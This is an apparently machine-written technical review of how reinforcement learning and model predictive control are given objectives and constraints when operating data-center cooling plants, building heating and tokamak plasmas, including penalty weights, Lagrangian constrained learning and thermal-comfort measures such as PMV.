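# Objectives and constraints in learned control of data-center cooling, buildings and tokamak plasmas

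## The three plants and how a learned controller is given its goal

Learned control is the use of machine learning to operate physical equipment. Engineers express a goal as a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that makes the score as high as possible. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts toward those that score well. Researchers have applied it to the cooling plants of data centers, to heating and cooling in offices and homes, and to the magnets of tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines used to study nuclear fusion.

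*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 estimate that space cooling uses about 10% of the world's electricity. Reinforcement learning (RL) has still had limited testing on some kinds of real equipment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed RL trials in homes. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks in Switzerland, the United States and China on which RL has been demonstrated for magnetic control.

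### Cooling plants, buildings and tokamaks

Almost all the electricity a server draws becomes heat. In a typical air-cooled data center, fans blow air through the servers, and the warmed air passes over coils of cold water, which carries the heat out of the hall. The rest of the equipment resembles that of any large chilled-water plant, which *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes as two loops that exchange heat but no water. The chilled-water loop carries heat to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into the condenser-water loop. The condenser water then goes to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. A controller can save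 energy because using more power in one machine can reduce the power another needs. Luo and colleagues' controller sometimes made the condenser water colder than the old rules did, so the tower used more power but the chillers ran more efficiently, and the plant's total power use fell.

Building systems also have an air side. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference a four-storey college building in Canada with ten air-handling units. Each unit mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, in proportions set by three dampers, then filters the mixture and blows it over heating and cooling coils. Ducts carry the air to variable-air-volume boxes, which throttle the flow into each zone. One of the ten units serves seven zones, made up of six classrooms and an office area. The temperature of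 the mixture is the average of the two air temperatures, weighted by their shares. With 20% outdoor air at 0 °C and return air at 21 °C, the coil receives air at 16.8 °C, and a larger share of outdoor air would require more heating. A house may have only a heat pump, some ducts and a thermostat.

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Tokamaks* describes three sets of coils. Toroidal field coils make a field that runs around the doughnut-shaped plasma. This field weakens with distance from the machine's central axis, which makes particles drift up or down. Twisting the field into a spiral averages out the drift, as *The Tokamak* (Voss, 2026) explains. A central solenoid twists the field by driving a current through the plasma, as a transformer would, and outer poloidal field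 coils control the plasma's position and shape. Contact with the wall cools the plasma and can damage the vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically (elongation) helps it hold heat but makes it more likely to move uncontrollably up or down. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports stabilizing a plasma on the Swiss tokamak TCV whose vertical instability grew at a rate above 1.4 kHz, so corrections had to come within a fraction of a millisecond.

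The table lists the inputs and outputs of one controller for each kind of plant. The chiller plants served a university campus and a mixed commercial building, where cooling demand varies more than in a Google data center.

| Plant | What the controller receives | What it commands | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) | 50 readings, among them temperatures, water flows and equipment status | 12 target values, and switching equipment on or off | Every 5 minutes |
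| Occupied house (Mulayim and colleagues) | Indoor temperature, heating power, weather forecast | The thermostat's target temperature | Every hour |
| TCV tokamak (Degrave and colleagues) | 34 magnetic flux loops, 38 field probes, 19 coil currents | Voltages for 19 coils | 10,000 times a second |

None of TCV's sensors reads the plasma's shape. Physicists have to infer it from the magnetic measurements.

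### Reward and policy

At each step, a learned rule called the policy turns the controller's readings into commands. The plant responds, and a formula converts the result into a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of rewards over time. Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

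Mulayim and colleagues built their reward for a house in Indiana mainly from two prices. Electricity cost $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Discomfort cost $3 per kelvin-hour (K h), meaning one degree away from the occupants' chosen temperature for one hour. Leaving aside a smaller charge for peak power, the reward for an hour is

reward = −(0.15 × kWh used + 3 × K h of discomfort).

Suppose that on a cold evening the heat pump needs 3 kWh to hold the chosen 20 °C for an hour, and 2 kWh if the room sits at 19.5 °C. (These consumption figures are invented; the prices are real.)

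| Choice | Energy cost | Discomfort cost | Reward | Reward if discomfort cost $0.20 per K h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C | $0.45 | $0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Let the room sit at 19.5 °C | $0.30 | $1.50 | −1.80 | −0.40 |

At $3 the warm room is the better choice, since half a degree costs ten times what the saved kilowatt-hour is worth, but at $0.20 the cool room is better.

The real controller did not behave as this arithmetic would suggest. On one cold day it generally kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preference and used 79.4 kWh, against 92.9 kWh on a comparable day under the ordinary thermostat schedule. This saved about $2, whereas a one-degree shortfall over 24 hours would cost $72 at the reward's prices. Mulayim and colleagues attributed the behavior to the weighting of energy against comfort. But in their design the discomfort price acted only indirectly,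 through small daily adjustments to a second, internal cost formula, and most of that formula's settings were still changing when the month ended. The reward sets the direction in which training pushes a controller, but a partly trained controller can still behave very differently from what the reward favors.

A learned controller sets quantities left out of its reward to whatever values make the rewarded goals easier to meet. Degrave and colleagues found that a controller trained only to hold a plasma's position and current produced a plasma with low elongation, which removes the vertical instability. The reward included neither elongation nor the better heat confinement that higher elongation brings.

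### Setpoints, actuators and fallback

Most building and cooling controllers are supervisory. They choose setpoints, which are target values such as a chilled-water temperature, and leave simpler controllers to reach them. The simpler controller is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adjusts a valve or compressor according to the gap between target and reading. Direct control removes this lower layer. The TCV policy sent voltage commands for the coils directly, replacing a nested set of separate controllers. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe using RL in buildings to tune an existing PID loop or to work in combination with a planner.

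A supervisory controller needs less authority over the machinery, and the layer beneath it can compensate for some of its mistakes, but the outcome can differ from what it planned. In the Indiana house, the algorithm planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in half-degree steps, and its sensor was in a different place from the algorithm's. The power drawn sometimes differed considerably from the plan, which made the data the controller learned from less reliable.

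Supervision also makes it easier to hand back control. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the building management system could return to a fallback controller, the rule-based Sequence of Operations, which decides when equipment runs and at what setpoints. On TCV, a conventional controller forms the plasma and hands over to the learned controller at a preset time, but a discharge lasts at most three seconds, so an operator has little chance to step in.

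### Learning in a simulator or on the plant

Those three seconds are also why the TCV policy was trained in simulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022), the machine needs 15 minutes to cool and reset after each attempt, and several research groups share it. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of a physics simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days, and loaded the finished policy onto the machine without further adjustment. During training they varied plasma resistance, pressure and current profile so that the policy would not depend on one exact set of conditions. The policy could also learn from crashes that nobody would want on the real machine. According to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, a simulated plasma that hits the wall earns a penalty and ends the run.

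Whatever a simulator omits cannot affect the score during training. The TCV simulator did not model how heat and current sources redistribute pressure and current inside the plasma. Karel van de Plassche, a Dutch fusion researcher, told Physics World that better simulation would need detailed physics of turbulence and the plasma's magnetic behavior. Degrave and colleagues knew their simulator was poor in some regions, so they included penalties and early termination in the objective to keep the policy out of them.

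Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they trained their controller on the plant itself, where readings every five minutes gave only about 300 examples a day. They also had months of older data, but the rule-based program had repeated the same commands so consistently that the energy predictions of models trained on its records often didn't depend on the commands. The team needed the learned controller's more varied choices to find out what each setting did. But exploring on a live plant is risky, and Chervonyi and colleagues give the overheating of a critical facility as an example. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues first trained their controller to imitate a month of past operation, then let it adapt while people lived there. The occupants reported discomfort on the second day, after indoor temperatures dropped.

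### The main rival: model predictive control

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant and a forecast to find the sequence of commands that best meets its objective over a fixed horizon. It carries out only the first command, then takes new readings and plans again. The controller in the Indiana house modeled the building as a single heat store that leaks to the outdoors and exchanges heat with the walls and furniture. Every hour it planned the next 24 hours, minimizing energy cost, discomfort and peak power draw. As with RL, someone has to write down the objective, and it can omit the same things.

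MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy relative to the ordinary schedule (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%), and RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Part of the saving came from a cooler house. After Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL, again too close to distinguish. RL appeared to need less setup, with about two days of control work for a new house compared with five for MPC. The trial covered one house, and the two methods ran in different winters.

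The line between RL and MPC is blurry, as Mulayim and colleagues acknowledge, because their RL controller also planned with a model of the house. The best-known case, Google's data-center cooling, is also ambiguous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it as RL unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, call that system's algorithm similar to their own, which they class as RL. This is good evidence that Google's system used RL, though "similar" leaves some doubt. MPC has also been used on tokamaks. A 2025 conference paper, cited in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), announces the first experimental demonstration of plasma shape control by MPC.

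### Four ways a cost escapes the specification

When the reward gives an undesirable effect too little weight, the effect still appears in the logs, and an operator can see the trade-off and change the weight. Effects that the specification misses are harder to catch, because the controller can make them worse while its score stays good. The specification can miss an effect in four ways: no sensor records it, it falls outside the metered boundary, averaging hides it, or it occurs after the planning horizon ends.

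Suppose a hallway thermostat reads 20 °C while someone at a desk beside a leaky window shivers. No sensor records the draft, so no reward formula can penalize it. Two of the three discomfort reports during the Indiana RL trial were of this sort. The thermostat setting, the measured temperature and the temperature the occupants had requested for those hours were all 18 °C, so the temperature term in the reward did not reflect their discomfort. The team learned of it only because it had also surveyed the occupants. Sensor readings can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues saw chiller temperature readings drift for a time and then jump when someone recalibrated the sensors.

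A controller can reduce its measured energy use by shifting consumption outside the metered boundary, the line around the equipment whose consumption counts. Luo and colleagues' reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use. The fans inside the buildings are outside the plant's metered boundary, so if warmer chilled water made them work harder, the extra electricity would not lower the reward. Water evaporated by the cooling towers would not lower it either.

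An average can hide periods of discomfort even when the sensors recorded them. In Indiana, the MPC controller regularly adjusted its penalty on discomfort, aiming to keep the share of people predicted to be dissatisfied, as calculated by a standard formula and averaged over time, below 10%. The average was 9.9%, but the worst value was 24.7%. The controller did not cause all of that peak, since the ordinary schedule also reached 21.8%, despite a better average of 7.3%.

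Finally, a controller's planning horizon sets how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions, and later consequences have little or no influence on its choices. Adishchev and colleagues' fusion controller, which has run only in simulation, acts every millisecond with a discount factor of 0.99, giving it an effective horizon of about 100 milliseconds. The plasma's density can take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve. The controller still kept density within roughly 0.15 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic meter of targets between 1.5 and 3.0 × 10¹⁹ in the example runs, so a short horizon does not always lead to poor control.

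Other teams worked around the limit. Utilities may charge for the highest power drawn in a month, but Mulayim and colleagues' planner looked only one day ahead, so they substituted a scaled-down charge on each day's peak. Luo and colleagues had to spread running time evenly across the chillers over several weeks. The order in which chillers switch on and off could change only every few weeks, far too slowly for a controller that acts every five minutes, so they did not let the controller choose it.

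## Penalty weights against hard limits

In the invented cold-evening example, keeping the room at 19.5 °C instead of 20 °C saves $0.15 of electricity and causes half a kelvin-hour of discomfort. The better choice therefore switches to 20 °C once the price of discomfort exceeds $0.30 per kelvin-hour, and raising the price further changes nothing. Control engineers call this threshold the shadow price of the limit, which is the cost of avoiding one more unit of violation. An engineer who wants the room at 20 °C can either set a price above the threshold or drop the price and forbid any other temperature.

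### The two formulations

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out both versions for one heating problem. Let ℓ_k be the energy a heat pump uses in step k, and c_k the number of degrees by which the room lies outside its comfort band. (What the band should contain is a separate question.) The soft formulation is

minimize E[ Σ (ℓ_k + w·c_k) ],

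and the hard formulation is

minimize E[ Σ ℓ_k ] subject to c_k = 0 at every step k,

where E means the average over weather and other chance events.

The soft problem always has a solution, but the designer has to choose the weight w. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the ratio of the energy and comfort weights as a way of selecting a point on the trade-off between the two. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial. A hard limit removes the need for a weight, but the problem may then have no solution. If a house is already too cold at six in the morning, it will violate the limit whatever the heat pump does, so the designer has to decide what the controller should do in that case.

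### When a weight acts as a limit

The example's $0.30 threshold is an instance of a general result about exact penalties. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states that if the weight on each violation is at least the largest shadow price of that limit, every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalized one. Liebeskind and colleagues take the version for MPC from Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. Above the threshold, the planner returns the hard-constrained plan if one exists. If none exists, its plan approaches the one with the least violation as the weight grows.

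This works only if the penalty grows in proportion to the violation. Suppose the cold-evening controller instead paid ρ dollars times the square of the shortfall. Lowering the room by v degrees for an hour would save $0.30v and cost $ρv², so the cheapest choice would be v = 0.15/ρ, which is 0.05 °C at ρ = 3. A larger ρ makes the shortfall smaller but never zero, because the squared penalty is always less than the saving when the shortfall is small enough. Some MPC designs use both a linear and a squared term, and *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) shows that such a penalty stays exact if the weight on the linear term is large enough.

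### Letting training set the weight

MPC can apply a limit to each step of its plan because it has a model that predicts the coming temperatures. A learner without such a model finds out about violations only by experiencing them, and researchers usually state its limit as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process is the mathematical setting of reinforcement learning: states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. A CMDP adds a second running total, for cost, with a ceiling d:

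maximize E[ Σ γ^k·r_k ] subject to J_c = E[ Σ γ_c^k·c_k ] ≤ d.

Here the reward r_k is minus the energy used, c_k is the comfort violation, and the γ terms discount later steps. Lagrangian learning solves this by giving the violation a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusting the price during training:

1. Estimate J_c, the discounted violation to expect from the current policy.
2. Improve the policy on the reward r_k − λ·c_k. This is the soft formulation with λ in place of w.
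3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), where η is a small step size. If the result falls below zero or above a cap λ_max, set it to whichever of the two it passed.
4. Repeat.

The penalty multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint more than allowed and falls while it violates it less. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, so that the policy has time to adapt to one multiplier value before the next.

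On the cold evening, λ starts at $0.05 per kelvin-hour, with d at zero and η at 0.2. The room drifts, and each hour of drift adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to λ, which reaches $0.35 after three updates. The controller now holds 20 °C, so the violation is zero and λ stays at $0.35, a weight just above the shadow price that training found by itself.

Suppose the constraint allows an average violation of 0.1 K h per hour. An hour of drift raises the price λ by $0.08 and an hour at 20 °C lowers it by $0.02, so λ stays near $0.30 and the room is half a degree too cold for one hour in five. This meets the average constraint exactly, but the room still breaks the temperature limit almost five times a day.

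A ceiling on the expected total violation is weaker than a limit at every step. Many hours with little or no violation can offset one hour with a large violation. The expectation also averages across possible weather, so a policy can meet the ceiling despite failing badly in a rare cold spell if it does well in ordinary weeks. Discounting weakens the ceiling further. With 15-minute steps and γ_c = 0.99, a violation six days ahead adds only 0.3% of its size to the total.

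Setting d to zero removes the loophole in theory. Violations cannot be negative, so their expected sum is zero only if every violation is zero with probability one. But if the heat pump is already at full power and the room is still half a degree too cold, the violation never reaches zero. The penalty weight then rises by 0.10 at each update until it reaches its cap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) applies a different kind of constrained learner to residential heating. It uses a log barrier, a penalty that climbs steeply as the policy's expected violation nears its ceiling, d. Barriers suit heating because the cheapest policy lies at the limit of what the constraint permits. The ceiling must be above zero, since no policy can have an expected violation below zero. A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and correct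 the action after the policy has chosen it, as the filter in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) does for a heat pump.

### The same heat pump under both formulations

Earlier comparisons of MPC with reinforcement learning usually gave each method only one formulation of comfort, so a difference in results could just as well have come from the formulation as from the method. Liebeskind and colleagues ran both methods with both formulations on the same simulated house.

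The house, a 192 m² home in Brussels, comes from BOPTEST, a public set of building simulators. It has floor heating from a 15 kW heat pump and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets how hard the compressor works, on a scale from 0 to 1. A family of five is home before 07:00 and after 20:00 on weekdays, and all weekend. The comfort band centers on 22.5 °C. For each episode the team drew the band's half-width at random, between 0.5 and 3 K for occupied hours and between 3 and 10 K for empty ones, and moved the times when the band switched between the two by up to an hour each day.

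The two learning algorithms were SAC (soft actor-critic) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Both train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and use its predictions to improve the policy. SAC also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. MPC, SAC and DDPG each ran at twelve weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 2. In this house, a kelvin-hour at w = 1 counts as much as 4 kWh of electricity, so the weights range from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour.

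For the hard formulation, MPC used a penalty weight of 1,000, above the exact-penalty threshold. The learners were Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, with d = 0 and the multiplier capped at 100. The team also trained ordinary SAC and DDPG with a fixed weight of 100, to compare them with learners whose multiplier had reached the cap.

Each learner trained for 1.2 million steps, about 34 years of simulated operation, and the team ran every configuration with five random seeds. They fixed ten 14-day episodes in advance, using five to tune the algorithms and five to test them. The results cover the three test episodes that fall outside summer, because the house needs heat then.

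| Controller | Energy per episode (kWh/m²) | Violation per episode (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Primal-dual DDPG (the Lagrangian version), hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

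At the lowest weights the best policy was to leave the heat pump off. The violation was then 2,390 K h per episode, an average of 7 K outside the band for two weeks. The controllers were optimizing the formula correctly, since at w = 0.02 a kelvin-hour of violation counts the same as only 0.08 kWh. MPC began to heat somewhere between w = 0.07 and 0.107, and the learned controllers began at lower weights. MPC plans 24 hours ahead and gives no value to heat left in the floor and walls after that, so it underestimates the benefit of heating.

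Energy use changed mainly between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. In that range, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took between 0.1 and 0.6 kWh of extra energy for the whole house. Between 0.375 and 2, the extra energy rose to as much as 6.5 kWh. Going from w = 2 to the hard formulation took an extra 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. Results reported at a single weight are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows where that weight falls on the curve.

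The choice of algorithm mattered less. At w = 2 the three controllers' energy use was within 2% of each other, although MPC had half the violation. MPC usually gave the better trade-off in the two cold test episodes, and SAC did in the mildest one. Two algorithms can also reach different points on nearly the same trade-off curve. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports 67% fewer comfort violations than rule-based control for one algorithm and 27.6% energy savings for another, in the same eight-zone simulated building. Those two figures alone don't show which algorithm controls the building better.

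In MPC, the hard formulation used 6.8% more energy than the soft penalty at w = 2, with 33% less violation. SAC-Lagrangian used 33% more energy than SAC at w = 2, with 43% less violation, and primal-dual DDPG used 30% more energy than DDPG, with 11% less violation. These percentages depend on where the grid of soft weights ended.

The 30% is also a poor estimate of how much energy a hard limit adds. MPC used about 2.3 kWh/m² at weights of both 100 and 1,000, and the two differed by 0.7%. At a weight of 100, SAC and DDPG used 3.10 and 2.83 kWh/m². Much of the learners' extra energy use seems to come from how they handle such a lopsided objective, and perhaps from their poorer information. MPC received exact forecasts for the whole day ahead, including the heat given off by people and appliances, and it estimated the hidden temperatures of the floor and walls. The learners had weather forecasts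 for five moments up to 12 hours ahead and no past readings.

### The cap as a hidden weight

None of the hard controllers kept the house inside its temperature band. Some episodes began with the room already outside the band, and the house had no cooling to lower the temperature when it was too warm. Model errors also contributed to MPC's violations, since its predictions were off by about 0.25 °C on two weeks of held-out data. All three controllers still did far better than the conventional PI controller, which had no forecast of when the band would narrow. Almost half of the PI controller's 59.1 K h of violations came in the two hours after the band switched. The hard MPC used 8% less energy than the PI controller, but the Lagrangian learners used 11 to 13% more.

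The bounds could not be met at every step, so the multiplier rose and never came back down, as it does in the cold room with the heat pump at full power. With d = 0 and violations that cannot be negative, J_c − d is never below zero, so the update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. λ reached its cap of 100 in all ten runs. When training ended, the estimated violation was still 15.5 to 20.1 with SAC-Lagrangian and 1.8 to 5.3 with primal-dual DDPG.

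The learners had in effect trained with a weight of 100, fifty times the largest weight on the grid. At that weight, one kelvin-hour counts as much as 400 kWh of electricity in this house. The energy result depends on this weight, though nobody chose it as a judgment about comfort. The Lagrangian method is supposed to spare the engineer from choosing a weight, but here setting λ_max amounted to choosing one.

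Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a positive d would let the multiplier settle at a finite value, but would also replace the limit at every step with a limit on the total.

The experiment simulated one house, one climate and one heating plant. Its forecasts were exact, and forecast errors could affect the two formulations differently. The team also fitted MPC's model to the simulator that MPC then controlled, an advantage MPC would not have in a real building.

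### Weights that fail in other buildings

A shadow price depends on the building and its weather, so a weight that works in one place can be too low in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition where one controller must run simulated commercial buildings it has never seen. The score is a weighted sum of lost comfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better. Their hard and soft MPC versions used the same model and solver and differed only in how they treated the comfort band.

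On the 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 scored 0.2% better than the hard limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, but matched the hard limit in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight of 3,000 scored 7.5% worse than the hard limit on the training scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings. A weight of 100,000 matched the hard limit on both sets. A safe weight is far above every shadow price the controller might meet, and a weight that high behaves like a hard limit.

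*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, divides the temperature and energy terms of the reward by scales fitted to each building. This keeps the two terms similar in size, so one weight can express the same preference in every building. This scaling doesn't guarantee that the weight exceeds the shadow price in each building.

A penalty can work better than a hard limit when comfort has a low weight. On the training scenarios, Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price of comfort at 0.15 in the score's units, about a quarter of the 0.6 weight that the score assigns to it. When they recalculated the scores with lower comfort weights, the penalty scored better than the limit at weights below 0.15, and 28% better at 0.006. A hard limit therefore makes the people who pay for a building spend too much if they value comfort at less than the cost of perfect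 compliance.

Treating large weights as equivalent to hard limits assumes that the controller finds the best solution, and a learner may not. Chen and colleagues also trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. With the score itself as the reward, PPO did not learn to keep the rooms in their band, even though the comfort weight was about four times the shadow price. They suspect that sharing one reward across all zones masks the signal from any single cold room.

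The Lagrangian version learned to keep comfort losses much lower, and by the end of training it had the best overall score of the learned policies. Its multiplier still didn't settle, even though it had a positive allowance d for comfort loss. After three million steps the multiplier had climbed from 1 to 61 in one run and to 50 in the other, because the loss fell below d only when training happened to simulate a nearly empty building. A positive d lets the multiplier settle only if the policy can keep the loss within it. MPC scored much better than all the learned policies. On the competition's hidden buildings, where lower scores are better, its hard version scored 0.0119, against 0.0354 for the Lagrangian policy at an earlier stage of its training.

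### Budgets in kelvin-hours

A resident cannot tell how comfortable a room will be under a penalty weight of 0.4. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the user set a discomfort budget α, measured in average kelvin-hours per step. With 15-minute steps, α = 0.02 allows an average deviation of 0.08 K outside the comfort band.

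Their MPC keeps a running account. After each step it adds α and subtracts v, the kelvin-hours of violation that actually occurred:

η(t) = η(t−1) + K_P·(α − v(t)).

The balance η then moves the edges of the comfort band. With the gain K_P that Shi and Jones used, the band widens by one degree for each unused kelvin-hour, minus a safety margin for prediction errors. The widening is capped at 1 K in the simulations and 0.5 K in the field trial. When η is zero or negative, the band is narrower than the user requested by the size of the margin. This resembles the multiplier update, but it runs while the building operates, and it changes the band instead of the multiplier.

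They tested it in the same simulated Brussels house, over the two weeks around the year's heaviest heating load, with noisy sensors and imperfect forecasts. A budget of 0.02 produced an average violation of 0.0198, and a budget of 0.05 produced 0.0496. Energy use was 2.32 and 2.24 kWh/m² respectively, against 3.48 for the built-in controller. Allowing two and a half times the discomfort cut energy use by only about 3%, so the trade-off is already flat at these budgets. Most of the saving over the built-in controller probably comes from the hours when the house is empty, when that controller still has a setpoint of 20.5 °C but the comfort band allows 16 °C.

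An ordinary MPC with a fixed weight could also finish near 0.02, but Shi and Jones had to try several weights to find it, and the violations came in a large burst early in the run. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024) limits how often the temperature leaves the band, so it treats a violation of a tenth of a degree as equal to one of three degrees. Measuring violations in kelvin-hours avoids this.

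The budget is still an average, and unused allowance builds up while nobody is home. On a weekday in the simulated house, a budget of 0.02 allows 1.92 K h over the whole day, and the controller can use nearly all of it in the 11 hours when the family is home. The average during occupied hours is then about 0.17 K, roughly twice the 0.08 K average over the full day. The cap on widening restrains how deep a planned excursion can go.

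Shi and Jones also ran the controller in an occupied Swiss house for three six-day periods. They set the lower edge of the band from the residents' feedback and treated the rooms as always occupied. Budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 gave average violations of 0.0145 and 0.0278. A budget of 0.050 gave only 0.0284, because the weather was mild and the house stayed warm with almost no heating in the last three days. One of the temperature drops came from a resident opening a window, and it counted against the budget like any other. The field runs can't show how much energy the method saves, because the heat pump's usual controller ran in February and the budget runs were between March and May.

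## How occupants' thermal comfort enters the reward

The formulas so far measure comfort by c_k, the number of degrees by which a room's temperature lies outside its band. How closely a comfort measure matches what people feel depends on its inputs, which have ranged from one thermometer to a statistical model of a single person's votes.

### Distance from a target or a band

The simplest penalty measures how far each zone is from one temperature. Leaving out its scaling constants, *Building2Building* uses

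comfort penalty = (1/Z) Σ (T_z − T_z*)²,

where Z is the number of zones, T_z the temperature of zone z and T_z* its target, which can change with an occupancy schedule. This needs only one thermometer per zone. But every departure from the target costs something, so the controller spends energy correcting drifts that nobody in the room would notice.

A band makes small drifts free:

c = max(0, T_low − T) + max(0, T − T_high).

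With limits of 20 and 26 °C, a room at 20.5 °C incurs no penalty and a room at 19 °C incurs a penalty of 1. On a cold day, the policy that uses the least energy without incurring a penalty holds the room at 20 °C, so the lower limit becomes the setpoint in practice.

Designers also choose how fast the penalty grows outside the band. Sinergym, software that connects learning algorithms to the EnergyPlus building simulator, offers a linear version and an exponential one. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) chose the linear version because the exponential one makes temperature deviations count for more than increases in power use. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) summed two curves for each zone, following a reward first written for a simulated data center. One is a bell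 curve centered on the target, and the other is flat across a band and slopes down outside it. The bell curve rewards moving toward the target even inside the band, and the slopes still penalize deviations far from the target, where the bell curve is nearly flat.

None of these shapes is based on measurements of how people feel. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) used a linear comfort term but acknowledges that comfort may not be linear in temperature. None of the shapes accounts for humidity, air speed, clothing or differences between people.

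Whether the comfort term reflects radiant heat depends on which temperature is measured. The simulated Brussels house of Liebeskind and colleagues outputs operative temperature, roughly the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, whereas a wall thermostat measures mostly air temperature. A controller moved from such a simulator to a real house may therefore receive a different quantity under the same name.

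### Predicted mean vote

The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed the predicted mean vote (PMV) in 1970, and the international standard ISO 7730 adopted it. It estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on average, from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). Four of its inputs describe the room: air temperature, mean radiant temperature (the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces), air speed and relative humidity. The other two are the occupants' metabolic rate and the insulation of their clothing. The equation is

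PMV = (0.303·e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) · L.

M is the metabolic rate in watts per square meter of skin. L is the heat the body produces minus the heat it would lose to the room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. For a seated office worker M is about 70, so the bracket equals 0.052, and an imbalance of 10 watts per square meter moves the vote by about half a point.

A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD):

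PPD = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²).

The predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) is 5% at a predicted mean vote of 0, 10% at ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. It never falls below 5%, because some people are dissatisfied in any room. The MPC controller in Indiana aimed to keep PPD at or below 10%, which corresponds to a vote within half a point of neutral. Its worst PPD was 24.7%, or a vote almost a full point from neutral.

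The next table applies both formulas to a room where the air is always at 22 °C. In the first row the surfaces are also at 22 °C, the air moves at 0.1 m/s, the humidity is 50%, and the occupant sits in winter indoor clothes. Each later row changes one of these.

| Change | PMV | Predicted dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | 5% |
| Walls and windows at 18 °C | −0.3 | 7% |
| Air speed 0.3 m/s | −0.2 | 6% |
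| Humidity 20% | −0.1 | 5% |
| Light summer clothes | −0.8 | 19% |
| Standing and doing light work | +0.6 | 13% |

A 20–26 °C comfort band gives all six rows a penalty of zero. PMV gives them different values, but the largest differences come from clothing and activity, which ordinary building sensors do not record. Designers therefore normally enter constants for both. If the constant is set for winter clothing and the occupants are in T-shirts, the controller calculates that 5% of them are dissatisfied, while the correct clothing value gives 19%.

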